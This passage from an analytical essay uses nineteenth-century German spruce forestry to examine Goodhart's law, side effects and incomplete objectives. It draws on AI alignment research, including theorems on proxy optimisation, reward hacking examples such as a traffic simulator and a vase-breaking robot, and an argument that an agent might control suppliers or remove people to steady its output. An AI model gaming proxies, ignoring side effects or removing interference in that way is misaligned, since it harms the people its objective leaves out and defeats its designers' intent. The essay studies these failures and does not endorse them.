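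Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of the pattern in the heavy-tailed column. They assume that the goal and the error are independent, that the goal has a finite average, and that the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's. Under these assumptions, as the minimum rises without limit, the average value of the goal among the selected cases approaches its average without selection. They also prove that selection can raise the goal as far as one likes if the error is independent of the goal, the error's tail thins out faster than an exponential one, and the goal has no upper limit. The paper is about training language models on human ratings, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors there do not seem to be independent.

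*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* examines the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers. It calls Goodhart's law weak when optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. For a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent exponential error, the correlation eventually drops to exactly zero and the goal levels off. With a power-law error of finite variance, the goal rises and then falls back to its average without selection. If both the goal and the error follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation approaches 1, so extreme selection works very well.

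The paper also estimates roughly how selective it is safe to be when errors have thick tails. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping much less than the top half may be counterproductive. To safely keep only the top 1 percent, the correlation would have to be about 0.99995. These figures come from particular distributions and are not a general rule, but they show that a measure can correlate highly with the goal overall and still be a poor guide to it among the highest scorers.

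All these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. The same paper also covers one worst case without that assumption, in which the error's tail is thickest when the goal is very low. Optimizing the measure then makes the goal worse without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence in two further cases. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative when errors tend to be high where the goal is low. For large values of m, the average goal among cases with a measure above m is approximately

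(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, so a is greater than b. This makes the fraction positive, and the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the measure among the selected cases goes to zero. They call this outcome benign.

The assumption that a is greater than b matters for the forest. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so selecting for a higher first harvest lowers the lasting yield. But the two are then negatively correlated across all plantings before any selection, so the first harvest would have been a bad measure from the start, and selection would not have made it one. In the jointly normal case, a measure that is positively correlated with the goal does not become harmful as selection gets stronger. The rise and fall in the table therefore requires a different shape of error.

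The second case in the paper has that shape. The goal follows an exponential distribution, so its minimum is zero, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be large when the goal is small. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal falls to zero. In this model a lighter tail makes it fall faster, so the common advice to fear heavy tails does not apply to every kind of dependence. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for a goal that falls to its minimum. By their definition the effect in the table's heavy-tailed column is only weak, although a harmful effect of this kind would be strong in the 2024 paper's terms.

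These theorems describe increasingly strict selection from a large population. German foresters chose among a handful of species, and this report has no estimates of how the errors of their first harvests were distributed. The tail results therefore can't show that the spruce forest was a Goodhart failure. The soil explanation suggests that dependence matters more than tails in this case, because the same process produced the high first harvest and reduced the later ones.

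*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), a paper on general-purpose AI, argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which a proxy breaks down without a mathematical description of its error. Foresters lacked such a description, but someone who knew how to examine the forest floor could have noticed raw humus building up under spruce long before the second harvest. A second kind of measurement can therefore help people anticipate a failure even when they can't calculate where it will begin.

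### Spruce against two alternatives

In the three-forest example, a forester who chooses by the first harvest picks spruce, which yields 140 units. A forester who could observe lasting yield would pick the planted mixed forest, which yields 120 units at every later harvest, compared with 105 for spruce. A perfect proxy would have prevented this loss of 15 units per later harvest, so the loss counts as a Goodhart failure under Hartig's mandate.

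The loss takes a long time to appear in the totals. After two harvests, or 160 years, the spruce has produced 245 units and the planted mixed forest 240. The mixed forest moves ahead only at the third harvest, with 360 units against 350. Anyone comparing total production would have had to wait 240 years to see that spruce was the worse choice, though the poor second crop would have been a warning.

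Even after its decline, the spruce yields 105 to the old forest's 100, so it never falls behind the old forest. The proxy can therefore fail when compared with the best available option and still lead to an improvement on the starting point. A historian who compares the plantation only with what came before it could miss the failure.

The comparison with the old forest also depends on the size of the decline. Plochmann's range of 20 to 30 percent would put later spruce harvests between 112 and 98. Spruce falls behind the old forest once the decline exceeds about 28.6 percent, so it does slightly worse with a 30 percent decline. The planted mixed forest stays ahead across the whole range, since spruce would match its 120 only if the decline were no more than about 14.3 percent. That result depends on the invented figure for the mixed plantation, and Scott's account contains no real one to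 replace it.

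## The view that the harm fell outside the objective

Suppose Plochmann was wrong about the later generations of spruce, and every harvest matched the first. A pure stand would then yield 140 units at each felling, and spruce would be best on any measure of timber, whether the first harvest, the later ones, the yearly average or the present value at any interest rate. The state would have no reason to regret its timber goal or its proxy, but the villagers would still have lost their grazing, fodder and firewood.

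| Forest (invented figures) | Timber, every harvest | Local use per rotation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mixed forest | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Planted mixed forest | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Pure spruce without any decline | 140 | 0 | 140 |

Local use falls from 50 to 0 here, as it did in the original example, where later spruce harvests dropped to 105. This is the best argument for calling the villagers' losses side effects. A historian can establish those losses without knowing anything about second or third harvests, for which the evidence is much thinner.

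In this table the villagers lose 50 units and the state gains 40, but a harm can be a side effect even when it is smaller than the benefit. If the old forest had given the villagers only 35 units, the spruce would have produced a net gain and still left them worse off.

### What the villagers and the woods lost

Farmers throughout Europe used woodland as extra farmland, according to Grewe's *Woodlands* (2011). Cattle, horses, goats and sheep foraged in broadleaved and mixed woods, and pigs ate acorns and beechnuts. Villagers cut grass and plucked leaves for winter fodder, and spread fallen leaves on their fields as fertilizer. In many regions these uses mattered almost more to country people than felling trees for wood.

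The losses could extend beyond the forest to farmland. *Mechanisms to exclude local people from forests* (Pichler, Schmid and Gingrich, 2021) describes how Austrian peasants fed and bedded their livestock with material from the woods and used the manure on their cropland. According to a land survey, people in the village of Konradsheim collected litter because they were short of straw. A household that lost access to litter could have less manure and a smaller grain harvest.

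Not everyone lost equally. Grewe finds that offences against forest law were especially common among small farmers who could not afford fodder, fertilizer or coal. Villagers with rights in the woods had also long tried to keep newcomers out. Some communities paid for schools, wells and roads by auctioning wood, so villagers could gain from timber too.

Foresters weren't the only cause of the decline in local use. Grewe thinks they managed to keep farmers out only once farming reforms or substitute materials had made people less dependent on the woods. In the Swiss canton of Valais, villagers kept grazing animals and gathering litter in the forest until the second half of the twentieth century. Gimmi and Buergi (2007), in *Using Oral History and Forest Management Plans*, attribute the end of these uses to changes in employment, demand and access to substitutes, as well as to regulation. A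 family that gave up its forest pasture because it found better work lost much less than a family that foresters drove out in 1820.

Local use could also damage the forest. Grewe considers it indisputable that people were gradually overusing the woods, and in some places heavy felling and grazing stopped the trees from growing back. The constant 50 units in the table rest on the assumption that villagers took no more than the old forest could sustain.

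Scott writes that about three-quarters of the species in the old forests were broadleaved, while spruce or Scots pine dominated the new ones. Bio4Climate's *Europe's forest management did not mitigate climate warming* reports that conifer forest in Europe has grown by 633,000 square kilometres since 1750, while broadleaved forest has shrunk by 436,000. Farmers, rather than foresters, caused some of that decrease by clearing much broadleaved forest for fields before 1850. The figures also do not separate Germany from the rest of Europe.

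Some of the diversity that disappeared had depended on the villagers. Grazing kept woods open, which helped trees that need a lot of light, such as oak. Grewe notes that the edges of the clearings had far more tree species than the dark conifer forests of the nineteenth century. According to *Agrarische Waldnutzungen in der Schweiz 1800 bis 1950*, a review of agricultural uses of forests, conservationists are now interested in the open stands that farming left behind in Switzerland. Excluding cattle could therefore change which species lived in a wood even where foresters planted nothing.

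### Indifference in the orders

Amodei and colleagues use the example of the robot and the vase to explain that an objective covering only the box implicitly gives no weight to anything else in the room, so the robot may do great damage for a tiny advantage. Suppose pure spruce yielded 121 units of timber at every harvest and the planted mixed forest 120. A forester with orders to grow the most timber would plant spruce, and the villagers would lose 30 units for the state's gain of one.

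Let w be the value the state gives to a unit of local use compared with a unit of timber:

value = timber + w × local use

An official who is indifferent to the villagers has a w of zero. With the figures in the table, spruce is best until w reaches two-thirds, the planted mixed forest is best from there up to 1, and the old forest is best above 1. An official who has never thought about grazing would therefore give the same order, to plant spruce, as one who has considered it and values it at half as much as timber.

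Amodei and colleagues distinguish side effects from reward hacking, in which an objective has an easy solution that scores well but defeats the designer's intention. They list Goodhart's law as one source of reward hacking. The practical difference is whether the task gets done. The robot that breaks the vase still moves the box to where the designer wanted it, while the robot that closes its eyes leaves the office dirty. Spruce logs were real timber, and merchants who bought them got what they paid for, so at the first harvest, at least, the forestry case was closer to a side effect than to reward hacking.

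A failed proxy can cause side effects, though. Amodei and colleagues point out that an easily measured signal used in training may leave out side effects that a full evaluation would penalize. If a prince wanted his forests to serve his subjects, but his foresters used timber volume as a convenient proxy, the loss of firewood would result from that poor proxy.

The paper also argues that side effects can be expected to be harmful on average because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. This applies to the old woods, which generations of villagers had shaped by grazing, cutting and gathering. A forest redesigned for another purpose was likely to suit the villagers less. The argument is weaker for woods that overuse had already ruined.

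### Who bears the cost

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone who takes no part in it. Amodei and colleagues write that people really care about avoiding negative externalities, and that avoiding side effects is a proxy for this. They add that there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

The same harm is often both a side effect and an externality, but the terms mean different things. A harm is a side effect if the objective doesn't cover it, and an externality if it falls on someone other than the principal. Suppose a prince orders his foresters to grow timber, and the deer he likes to hunt leave the plantation. His loss is a side effect but not an externality, because he is the principal. If he orders them to grow timber and drive out the cattle, the villagers' loss of grazing is an externality but not a side effect, because the order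 covers it.

The vase presumably belongs to the robot's owner, who has a good reason to correct the robot. A treasury has less reason to protect pasture that other people use. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives a similar example, in which biased software for assessing defendants before trial is more likely to harm the defendants than the buyers. It adds that future generations cannot penalize a company for harming them. Similarly, people who inherit an exhausted forest cannot penalize those who planted it.

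The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that harms of this kind are reciprocal. Cattle damage young trees, and plantations deprive cattle of pasture, so someone has to decide whose interest gives way. Suppose the only choice is between the old forest and spruce that never declines. If the villagers have a right to graze, they will want at least 50 units to give it up, but the owner gains only 40 by planting. If the owner has the right to plant, the villagers would offer up to 50 to stop him, which is more than the 40 he would gain.

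The old forest survives in both cases, provided that bargaining costs nothing and the villagers can pay. But villagers who could not afford coal or fodder could hardly have paid a landowner to keep it, so it mattered a great deal to them whether the law recognized their rights.

### Missing values and missing facts

Scientific forestry left two different things "unmodeled". Its objective omitted local use of the forest, which is a matter of value, and the foresters' understanding of how timber grows omitted the work of soil organisms, which is a matter of fact.

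Better knowledge corrects only failures caused by missing facts. A forester who follows Hartig's rule and fully understands the soil will protect the organisms in it, because his later harvests depend on them. But even if he also knows exactly what each household takes from the forest, his orders give him no reason to preserve that use. In the original example, he plants the mixed forest and local use falls from 50 units to 30. The villagers keep those 30 units only because a mixed forest happens to produce more timber in the long run.

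Amodei and colleagues similarly distinguish a wrong objective from a correct one that a system pursues with poor data or too simple a model. In the strict sense, then, the loss of local use is a side effect, but the failure of the second harvest is not.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses a wider definition. It counts as a side effect any undesired effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones, including those caused by a lack of knowledge. In one of its examples, self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. The rule against hitting obstacles was sound, but the cars had no information that edging forward would startle the birds. By this definition, the damage to the soil is also a side effect. That may suit engineers who want to catch every kind of undesired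 effect, but it puts the poor second harvest and the lost pasture in one class, although a soil scientist could have helped only with the harvest.

The same thing can be missing in both ways. If someone values fungi and beetles for their own sake, losing them is a side effect, however it affects the timber. A missing fact may also make no difference to the decision. The fully informed owner, for example, still plants spruce to maximize soil rent at 3 per cent.

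Scott treats the two omissions together, writing that a whole world "outside the brackets" of forestry science came back to haunt it. That is fair for the neglected soil, but the lost grazing mainly hurt the villagers rather than forestry.

### Oversight or conflict of interest

Guha's correction, that officials tried to control or stamp out the villagers' uses, is a serious problem for this view. An official who plants knowing that people will lose their pasture has put the state's interest ahead of theirs, not overlooked their loss. Calling that loss a side effect makes his choice sound like an accident.

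There is good evidence that foresters knew about the uses that farmers lost. They had a disparaging word for farming in the forest, *Nebennutzungen*, or "peripheral uses". Grewe explains that they wanted to stop it because they found it very hard to prove gradual overuse where trees of many kinds and ages grew together and farmers used the wood for several purposes. They apparently favoured conifers partly because conifers eliminated uses such as grazing.

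The Austrian government discussed a draft of its 1852 Forest Act at a congress in Vienna in March 1849, and Pichler and colleagues use the printed minutes. The members included forest officials, landowners and industrialists. Peasants who used forests they did not own, the largest group of users, had no say. One delegate, Count Kazimierz Krasicki, called their rights of use an obstacle to good management and complained that owners had to manage their forests for the people who held these rights. Liberal landowners wanted to exclude such peasants permanently in exchange for money. The ministry invoked the common good, but by this it meant the interests of people who needed timber, especially townspeople and industrialists. The Act regulated a long list of "side uses", including grazing and the collection of deadwood and litter, so the legislators knew about these uses.

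This is imperfect evidence for Prussia and Saxony because most Austrian forests were private, peasants owned a good share of them, and the congress met decades after scientific forestry began. But the attitude was common elsewhere. According to *Transition from traditional to modern forest management shaped the spatial extent*, a study of cattle pasturing in the Białowieża forest, people came to regard informal uses of Europe's lowland forests as obsolete or even harmful. Hölzl and Oosthoek describe modern forestry as partly a project to gain control over land and people. If officials shared that aim, they would have counted excluding villagers as a success.

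How much this objection damages the side-effect view depends on what a particular official wanted. If he wanted the cattle gone for the sake of control, their removal was part of his objective, and the side-effect diagnosis is wrong. If he knew about the grazing and gave it little weight, the loss of grazing still fell outside the timber orders his foresters carried out, and it was still an externality, as factory smoke is whether or not the owner has noticed it. But it was not an oversight, and telling him about it would not have changed his order. A historian cannot tell these two kinds of official apart by looking at the spruce, and needs documents like the Vienna minutes.

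Saisubramanian and colleagues consider a user who learns that a system has an unavoidable side effect and accepts the system as it is. They conclude that this is not a value alignment problem, meaning a mismatch between the system's objective and human values. This makes sense when the user suffers the harm, as when a system scratches the user's own wall. In the forestry case, officials accepted losses that fell on villagers, so their acceptance shows only that the foresters' orders matched what the officials wanted.

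Much of the loss was also avoidable, at least in the invented figures. The villagers lose 50 units with pure spruce but would lose only 20 with a planted mixed forest.

Officials could also know that peasants used the forest but not know how much it mattered to them. In Vienna the ministry spoke of the growing demand for fuelwood from industries and cities, and did not mention the wood that local peasants collected. Peasants protested in many places, but the people who could best have described the loss had no seat at the congress. So some officials may have set w too low partly out of ignorance and partly out of interest.

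Oversight better explains many of the ecological losses. Grewe writes that ecological concerns played no part in eighteenth-century thinking about sustainable forests. Foresters deliberately suppressed unwanted trees and plants, but they had no obvious reason to get rid of the lichens and birds that depended on that vegetation.

### Widening the objective

A critic can accept that the villagers' losses fell outside the objective and reply that the objective was therefore too narrow. If the state should have acted for everyone affected, timber alone was the wrong goal. Amodei and colleagues give this argument some support, since they class side effects under wrong objectives. Foresters later took a broader view. *Three hundred years of applied sustainability in forestry* (Schmithüsen, 2013) describes a shift from sustainable wood production to managing forests for several purposes.

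This reply's logic is sound. If timber and local use count equally, even spruce that never declines has the lowest total in the table. The same reasoning applies to any side effect, because one can always add the missing item to the objective.

But the critic has then changed the principal, and needs to explain why the state owed the villagers this consideration. It may well have owed it to them. Hölzl and Oosthoek mention environmental historians who see conflicts over forests as disputes about the just distribution of natural resources. That seems to describe the disagreement better than "misspecified objective" does.

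A wider objective does not remove the conflict either. The old forest and the planted mixed forest tie at 150, but the state is 20 units better off with the planted one and the villagers with the old one. A small change in w can make either forest score higher. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that people find it hard to balance a task against its side effects when the two are measured in different units. Real grazing, medicines and timber have no common unit, so someone has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another.

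A constraint makes part of that decision easier. If the state requires every forest to provide at least 30 units of local use, the forester plants the mixed forest and harvests 120 units of timber instead of the 140 that spruce would have yielded without any decline. He does not need to know how much timber a cow's grazing is worth, although someone still has to choose the minimum.

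## The view that all three are one failure of omission

Some writers hold that wrong goals, failed proxies and side effects are all the same failure, in which an objective leaves out something that matters and the agent then sacrifices it. In the forestry case, a required minimum for local use protects grazing and firewood only because someone thought to name them. The treasury would have to set separate minimums for sap, medicines and lichens, and to be cautious it would have to list everything that anyone might later miss.

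In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Russell (2014) wrote that when a system optimizes a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. He added that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those other variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

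All three diagnoses of the forest can be stated as omissions. The prince who ordered revenue left out cheap fuel for his towns, and the official who counted timber left out the villagers' cattle. Even the failed proxy seems to fit, since a forester who ranks trees by their first harvest leaves out all later harvests.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explicitly treat misalignment as the general description of problems that AI researchers list separately, including side effects and reward hacking. They find the same difficulty in contracts, because people can rarely write down what an agent should do in every circumstance. For example, a designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when the robot has two, getting the coffee and avoiding hurting anyone in the break room.

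### A model of an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) turns this idea into a mathematical model. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, restates the model to apply beyond AI and replaces one of its main conditions.

The model describes a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each *feature* that affects how good the state is. In a forest, the features might be timber, grazing and firewood. Each feature has a minimum value. *True utility* depends on all the features and, in the basic version, rises with each of them. The *proxy* depends on only some of them. "Proxy" has a wider meaning here than in the earlier sections, because it covers any incomplete objective, even if nobody adopted it for ease of measurement. A *cost constraint* limits which states are possible. Increasing any feature always raises the cost,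 so the agent cannot have unlimited amounts of everything.

Under these assumptions, if the forester's changes settle on a state that maximizes the proxy, every unmentioned feature ends up at its floor. Suppose the forester's orders mention only timber, and the wood still contains some pasture. He can give up a little pasture to free some resources. Because the resources needed change without sudden jumps, he can use the freed resources to grow at least a little more timber, so the wood did not yet maximize timber. The same argument applies as long as any pasture remains, and to every other feature that the orders leave out.

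Neth gives an example with two features, which could be happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the constraint is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

In the best state, x and y are both about 3.32 and true utility is 6.64. But suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximizing x pushes y down to zero, where it still uses 1 of the 20 units in the constraint and leaves 19 for 2^x. So x reaches about 4.25, which is also the true utility.

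From a start at (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25, though it can rise first. The starting state uses only 16 of the 20 units, so an agent can raise x to about 3.58 without reducing y, which brings true utility to 6.58. After that, x can grow only if y shrinks, and each further gain of the same size requires a larger cut in y. At (4, 2) true utility is back to 6, and gaining the last quarter of a unit of x requires giving up the remaining two units of y.

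From (2, 2), the same optimization raises true utility from 4 to about 4.25. An agent that left y alone for as long as possible would pass through (4, 2), where utility is 6, and then lose most of that gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's larger example is a system that recommends content online. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. A proxy containing any other pair of features eventually produces a loss too. If no feature can go below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximizing the sum of revenue and engagement gives about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

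### When reaching the floor makes things worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a feature at its floor is not necessarily a loss. To identify the harmful cases, they use a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It concerns the set of states that the cost constraint allows, ignoring the floors, and whose true utility is at least some chosen level. Compactness requires this set to be bounded and to include its own edges, whatever the level. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction eventually violates the cost constraint or brings true utility below the chosen level.

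The example with happiness and beauty satisfies this condition. x can never exceed about 4.32, however far y falls, so gains in x cannot make up for an ever larger loss of y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness is exactly the condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy can lower utility arbitrarily far. Optimization will eventually push utility to any given level or below if the floor of an unmentioned feature is low enough.

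Compactness fails in another of Neth's examples, where the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x the agent gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Maximizing the proxy therefore also maximizes true utility, even though it reduces x to its minimum.

Neth finds Compactness too weak because it does not guarantee that anything gets worse. An agent that starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off, because y cannot fall below zero. If the floor were −10, the same agent would finish with a true utility of about −5.7. The theorem shows only that optimization would be harmful if the floors were low enough, so someone still has to find out how low they are. For grazing the floor is zero, since villagers cannot feed a negative number of cattle.

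Neth also finds Compactness too strong, because it rules out every utility function that has a lower limit. If utility can never fall below zero, every affordable state has a utility of at least zero. Without floors, those states extend without limit, so the set is not bounded. But proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by converting x + y to a scale between 0 and 1 that keeps all states in the same order. Compactness no longer holds, but the move from (3, 3) to the corner is still a change for the worse.

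He proposes two other conditions. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every state with the highest true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then cannot lead to a best state. To make the condition plausible, Neth imagines the features as people bargaining over fixed resources. An optimal settlement would give something to at least one person whom the proxy does not represent.

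*Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature starts above its floor and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they were at the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the agent starts, while Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2).

Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse. This helps with forests, because timber, pasture and medicines have no common unit. But historians would have to agree on the ranking before they could apply the condition, and they disagree about much of it. In the invented figures for spruce without any decline, if timber and local use count equally, the spruce totals 140 and the old forest 150, so Actual Balance holds with the old forest as the starting point. If the old forest had provided only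 35 units of local use, the condition would fail.

Neth supports Actual Balance by arguing that things are the way they are for some reason, so people should not change them radically when they cannot measure everything that matters. This is a good argument for caution about changing a healthy mixed wood that villagers had used for centuries, but a weaker one in the case of the ruined woods of the Palatinate in the 1760s.

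### Two measures of the loss

Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the true utility of the best possible state minus that of the state that maximizes the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* uses the starting state instead of the best possible one, so a negative figure means an improvement. The next table gives both losses for his example and for pure spruce with its original decline from 140 to 105. For the forest, the starting state is the old mixed wood, and the table gives the losses at each later harvest.

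| Case (invented figures) | Best state | Start | Result | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, from (3, 3) | 6.64 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.4 | 1.75 |
| Two features, from (2, 2) | 6.64 | 4 | 4.25 | 2.4 | −0.25 |
| Spruce, timber only | 120 | 100 | 105 | 15 | −5 |
| Spruce, timber plus local use | 150 | 150 | 105 | 45 | 45 |

For a treasury that cares only about timber, the two measures distinguish a missed opportunity from a decline. People easily confuse the two when they call the spruce forest a failure.

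Ideal loss also measures how much a better objective is worth. Neth points out that finding and maximizing the true utility function has costs, and is worthwhile only if they do not exceed the ideal loss. By this reasoning, the treasury should have been willing to pay up to 15 units per later harvest for a way to choose trees by their lasting yield.

### Whether the omitted things compete

The proof requires that a little of an omitted feature can be traded for a little of a measured one. Wang and Huang (2026) model this trade-off explicitly in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, but an evaluator checks only some of them. The agent responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the principal's real goals. Wang and Huang prove that the agent will put too little effort into the unchecked aspects,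 or at best the right amount.

Suppose a forester divides 100 days between timber and pasture, which his principal values equally. The benefit from each is the square root of the days spent on it, so the best division is 50 and 50. His superiors check only the timber, and his behaviour depends half on their evaluation and half on the principal's goals. In effect, he gives timber its full weight and pasture half, so he spends 80 days on timber and 20 on pasture. A forester with some regard for the villagers therefore still spends some time on their pasture, whereas one who cared only about the evaluation would spend none, which is the extreme result that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict.

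Without the budget, he could improve the timber and leave the pasture alone. Some of the omitted uses of a forest may also have competed little with timber. Grazing clearly competed with planted spruce, but the villagers' worship in the woods took hardly any timber. A forester whose orders mention only timber gains almost nothing by ending the worship, and if it ended anyway, the theorem does not explain why. Similarly, the robot carrying a box breaks the vase in its path because going around would take longer, but it has no reason to touch a vase in the corner.

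An omitted feature can even help a measured one. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that two tasks are substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements when it lowers that cost. Soil life and timber are complements over several harvests. If healthy soil saves more resources than its maintenance uses, the forester frees none by giving it up, and the proof no longer applies to it. Likewise, in the original three-forest example, a well-informed forester who maximizes lasting timber leaves local use at 30 units, although its floor is zero.

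A defender of the theorem can reply that the table offers only three forests. With more choices, the forester could keep taking a few more units of pasture to grow slightly more timber until the villagers had no pasture left. Whether this could happen depends on how timber and grazing interact in real woods.

### The long run and imperfect control

The theorem describes where optimization ends, but not how quickly it gets there. The German foresters never reached that point because they could not keep everyone out of the woods. Neth accepts that a lack of control can prevent a proxy from failing, but thinks it unwise to rely on this. He also emphasizes that optimizing a proxy may improve things in the short run, which could mean eighty years for a spruce forest.

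*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects to Russell's remark on different grounds. It argues that an optimizer is likely to push the remaining variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly. An agent unsure of what its plans depend on would presumably hold back. The spruce forest suggests a limit to this objection, because ignorance makes an agent careful only if the agent is aware of it. Foresters planted large areas of spruce while knowing little about how it would affect the soil.

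A more modest target might also seem to remove the danger. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an agent that must make a certain number of widgets and loses points according to the square of any miss. At first it seems to have no reason to do anything extreme. In an uncertain world, though, its expected score is

−variance − (average − target)²

so it can gain by making its output unusually steady, even if that means controlling its suppliers or removing people who might interfere.

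Hartig's rule included a similar demand, since it called for a constant volume as well as a large one. Suppose officials want exactly 100 units of wood a year and score foresters by the negative of the squared difference from that target. A mixed stand averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 10, so its expected score is −100. A uniform stand averages only 95 units but has a standard deviation of 1, so its expected score is −26. The forester chooses the uniform stand although it produces less wood. An objective that leaves out diversity can therefore reduce it even when nobody is trying to maximize the harvest.

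### Proxies that only correlate with the goal

Neth calls a proxy a *subset proxy* if it depends on some of the features that matter and omits the rest. A proxy may instead include all the right features but weigh them badly, as when someone adds up timber and grazing equally although grazing matters twice as much. It may also consist of something nobody values for itself but which usually accompanies what they do value, like the bleach in the example of the cleaning robot. It seems odd to call this last kind an omission, because its main fault is rewarding something useless.

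*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking for such measures. The definition starts from a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's traffic simulations, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave like typical human drivers. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a system to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and total commuting time was longer than under the base policy.

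Early growth in the old mixed woods could have been a correlated proxy of this kind, with traditional management as the base policy. In the invented figures, however, pure spruce does not count as reward hacking when the true reward is lasting timber, because it yields 105 units, compared with 100 under the base policy. The definition covers only cases with a positive actual loss, so it leaves out the ideal loss of 15 units, which was the reason for calling the choice of spruce a Goodhart failure.

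Neth can partly extend the theorem to correlated proxies, because its proof does not require true utility to rise with the feature in the proxy. If people value only x and the proxy is y, maximizing y still drives x to its floor. This could explain why correlations disappear under optimization, and it is a good explanation for spruce that grows fast by using nutrients the next crop will need.

The explanation still requires x and y to compete. When a plantation does best by luck and copies of it do worse, nobody has traded one valuable feature for another. The model of omitted features includes nothing like the random error in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, so it covers some of the Goodhart variants better than others.

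### A complete objective and a mistaken forester

The model also cannot represent false beliefs. Neth says that it contains no uncertainty, and its agent always reaches the state with the highest proxy value, so the agent is never wrong about what its actions will do. He briefly describes an extension in which each feature stands for its expected value. That allows for risk, but it does not distinguish what an agent expects from what will happen.

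A forester can make such a mistake even when his orders leave nothing out. Suppose a treasury wants only lasting timber and tells him so, but he believes that every spruce harvest will match the first. He plants spruce, and the treasury loses its 15 units on each later harvest. Adding soil fertility to his orders would not have helped unless he also learned that spruce was using it up.

Someone who believes in a single failure might answer that the forester omitted a fact about soil. That is true in one of the two senses of "unmodeled", but the theorem does not cover that kind of omission. Its proof depends on an agent giving up something valuable to get more of what the objective includes. The forester in this example was trying to get the most lasting timber, which was all his treasury valued.

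The spruce forest is therefore partly a case of omission from the objective if foresters knew that later harvests would yield less and planted spruce for the first one, because their objective left out the later harvests. If they expected every harvest to be equally good, better information would have been enough to change their choice.

### Whose utility the model uses

The model requires a single true utility function. Where the features represent the well-being of different people, Neth assumes that someone has already found a way to compare their gains and losses. But much of the dispute over German forests is about that comparison. As with the choice of principal, the historian has to decide whose utility counts before using the model. The loss of grazing is not a proxy failure if only the treasury's utility counts and the treasury places no value on grazing.

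Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognize the problem. They argue that any coherent measure of social welfare requires collective judgments about which values to pursue, so some misalignment with some people's values is inevitable. They also note that a person hired to carry boxes would walk around the vase even if the contract did not mention it. Law and custom supply implied terms, and the worker expects consequences for ignoring them, perhaps a financial loss, a damaged reputation or a guilty conscience.

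Such terms do not protect everyone, as the case of the foresters shows. The foresters too lived among laws and customs, but their profession regarded grazing as a nuisance and some laws restricted it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that side effects occur because designers cannot think of everything, but many officials had certainly thought of the cattle.

Calling all three failures omissions hides who would want a remedy and what they would need to learn. A treasury with the wrong goal has reason to regret its orders, and foresters whose proxy failed have reason to look for a better measure. A treasury that harmed only the villagers may have no reason of its own to change anything.

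The single model is useful even before anyone knows which diagnosis is right. An official in 1800 could not have known how the second crop of spruce would grow, or whether the state would later change its mind about what forests were for. But he could have asked which unmeasured things needed the same land, light or nutrients as the timber, and expected those to suffer. They would have included grazing and perhaps future harvests. The model also explains why several kinds of harm could appear together, since planting spruce over a large area can take resources from many things at once.

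Such a list could become long. Wang and Huang argue that when an AI agent uses several tools, an evaluator has to check how the tools work together as well as how the agent uses each one. If ten tools all interact in pairs, the evaluator has 45 pairs to check as well as the ten tools. A mixed wood with ten interacting species and uses would pose the same problem. Planting a single species leaves far fewer relationships to monitor, which helps explain why foresters found pure spruce easier to manage.

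## Whether the planted forests failed to deliver timber

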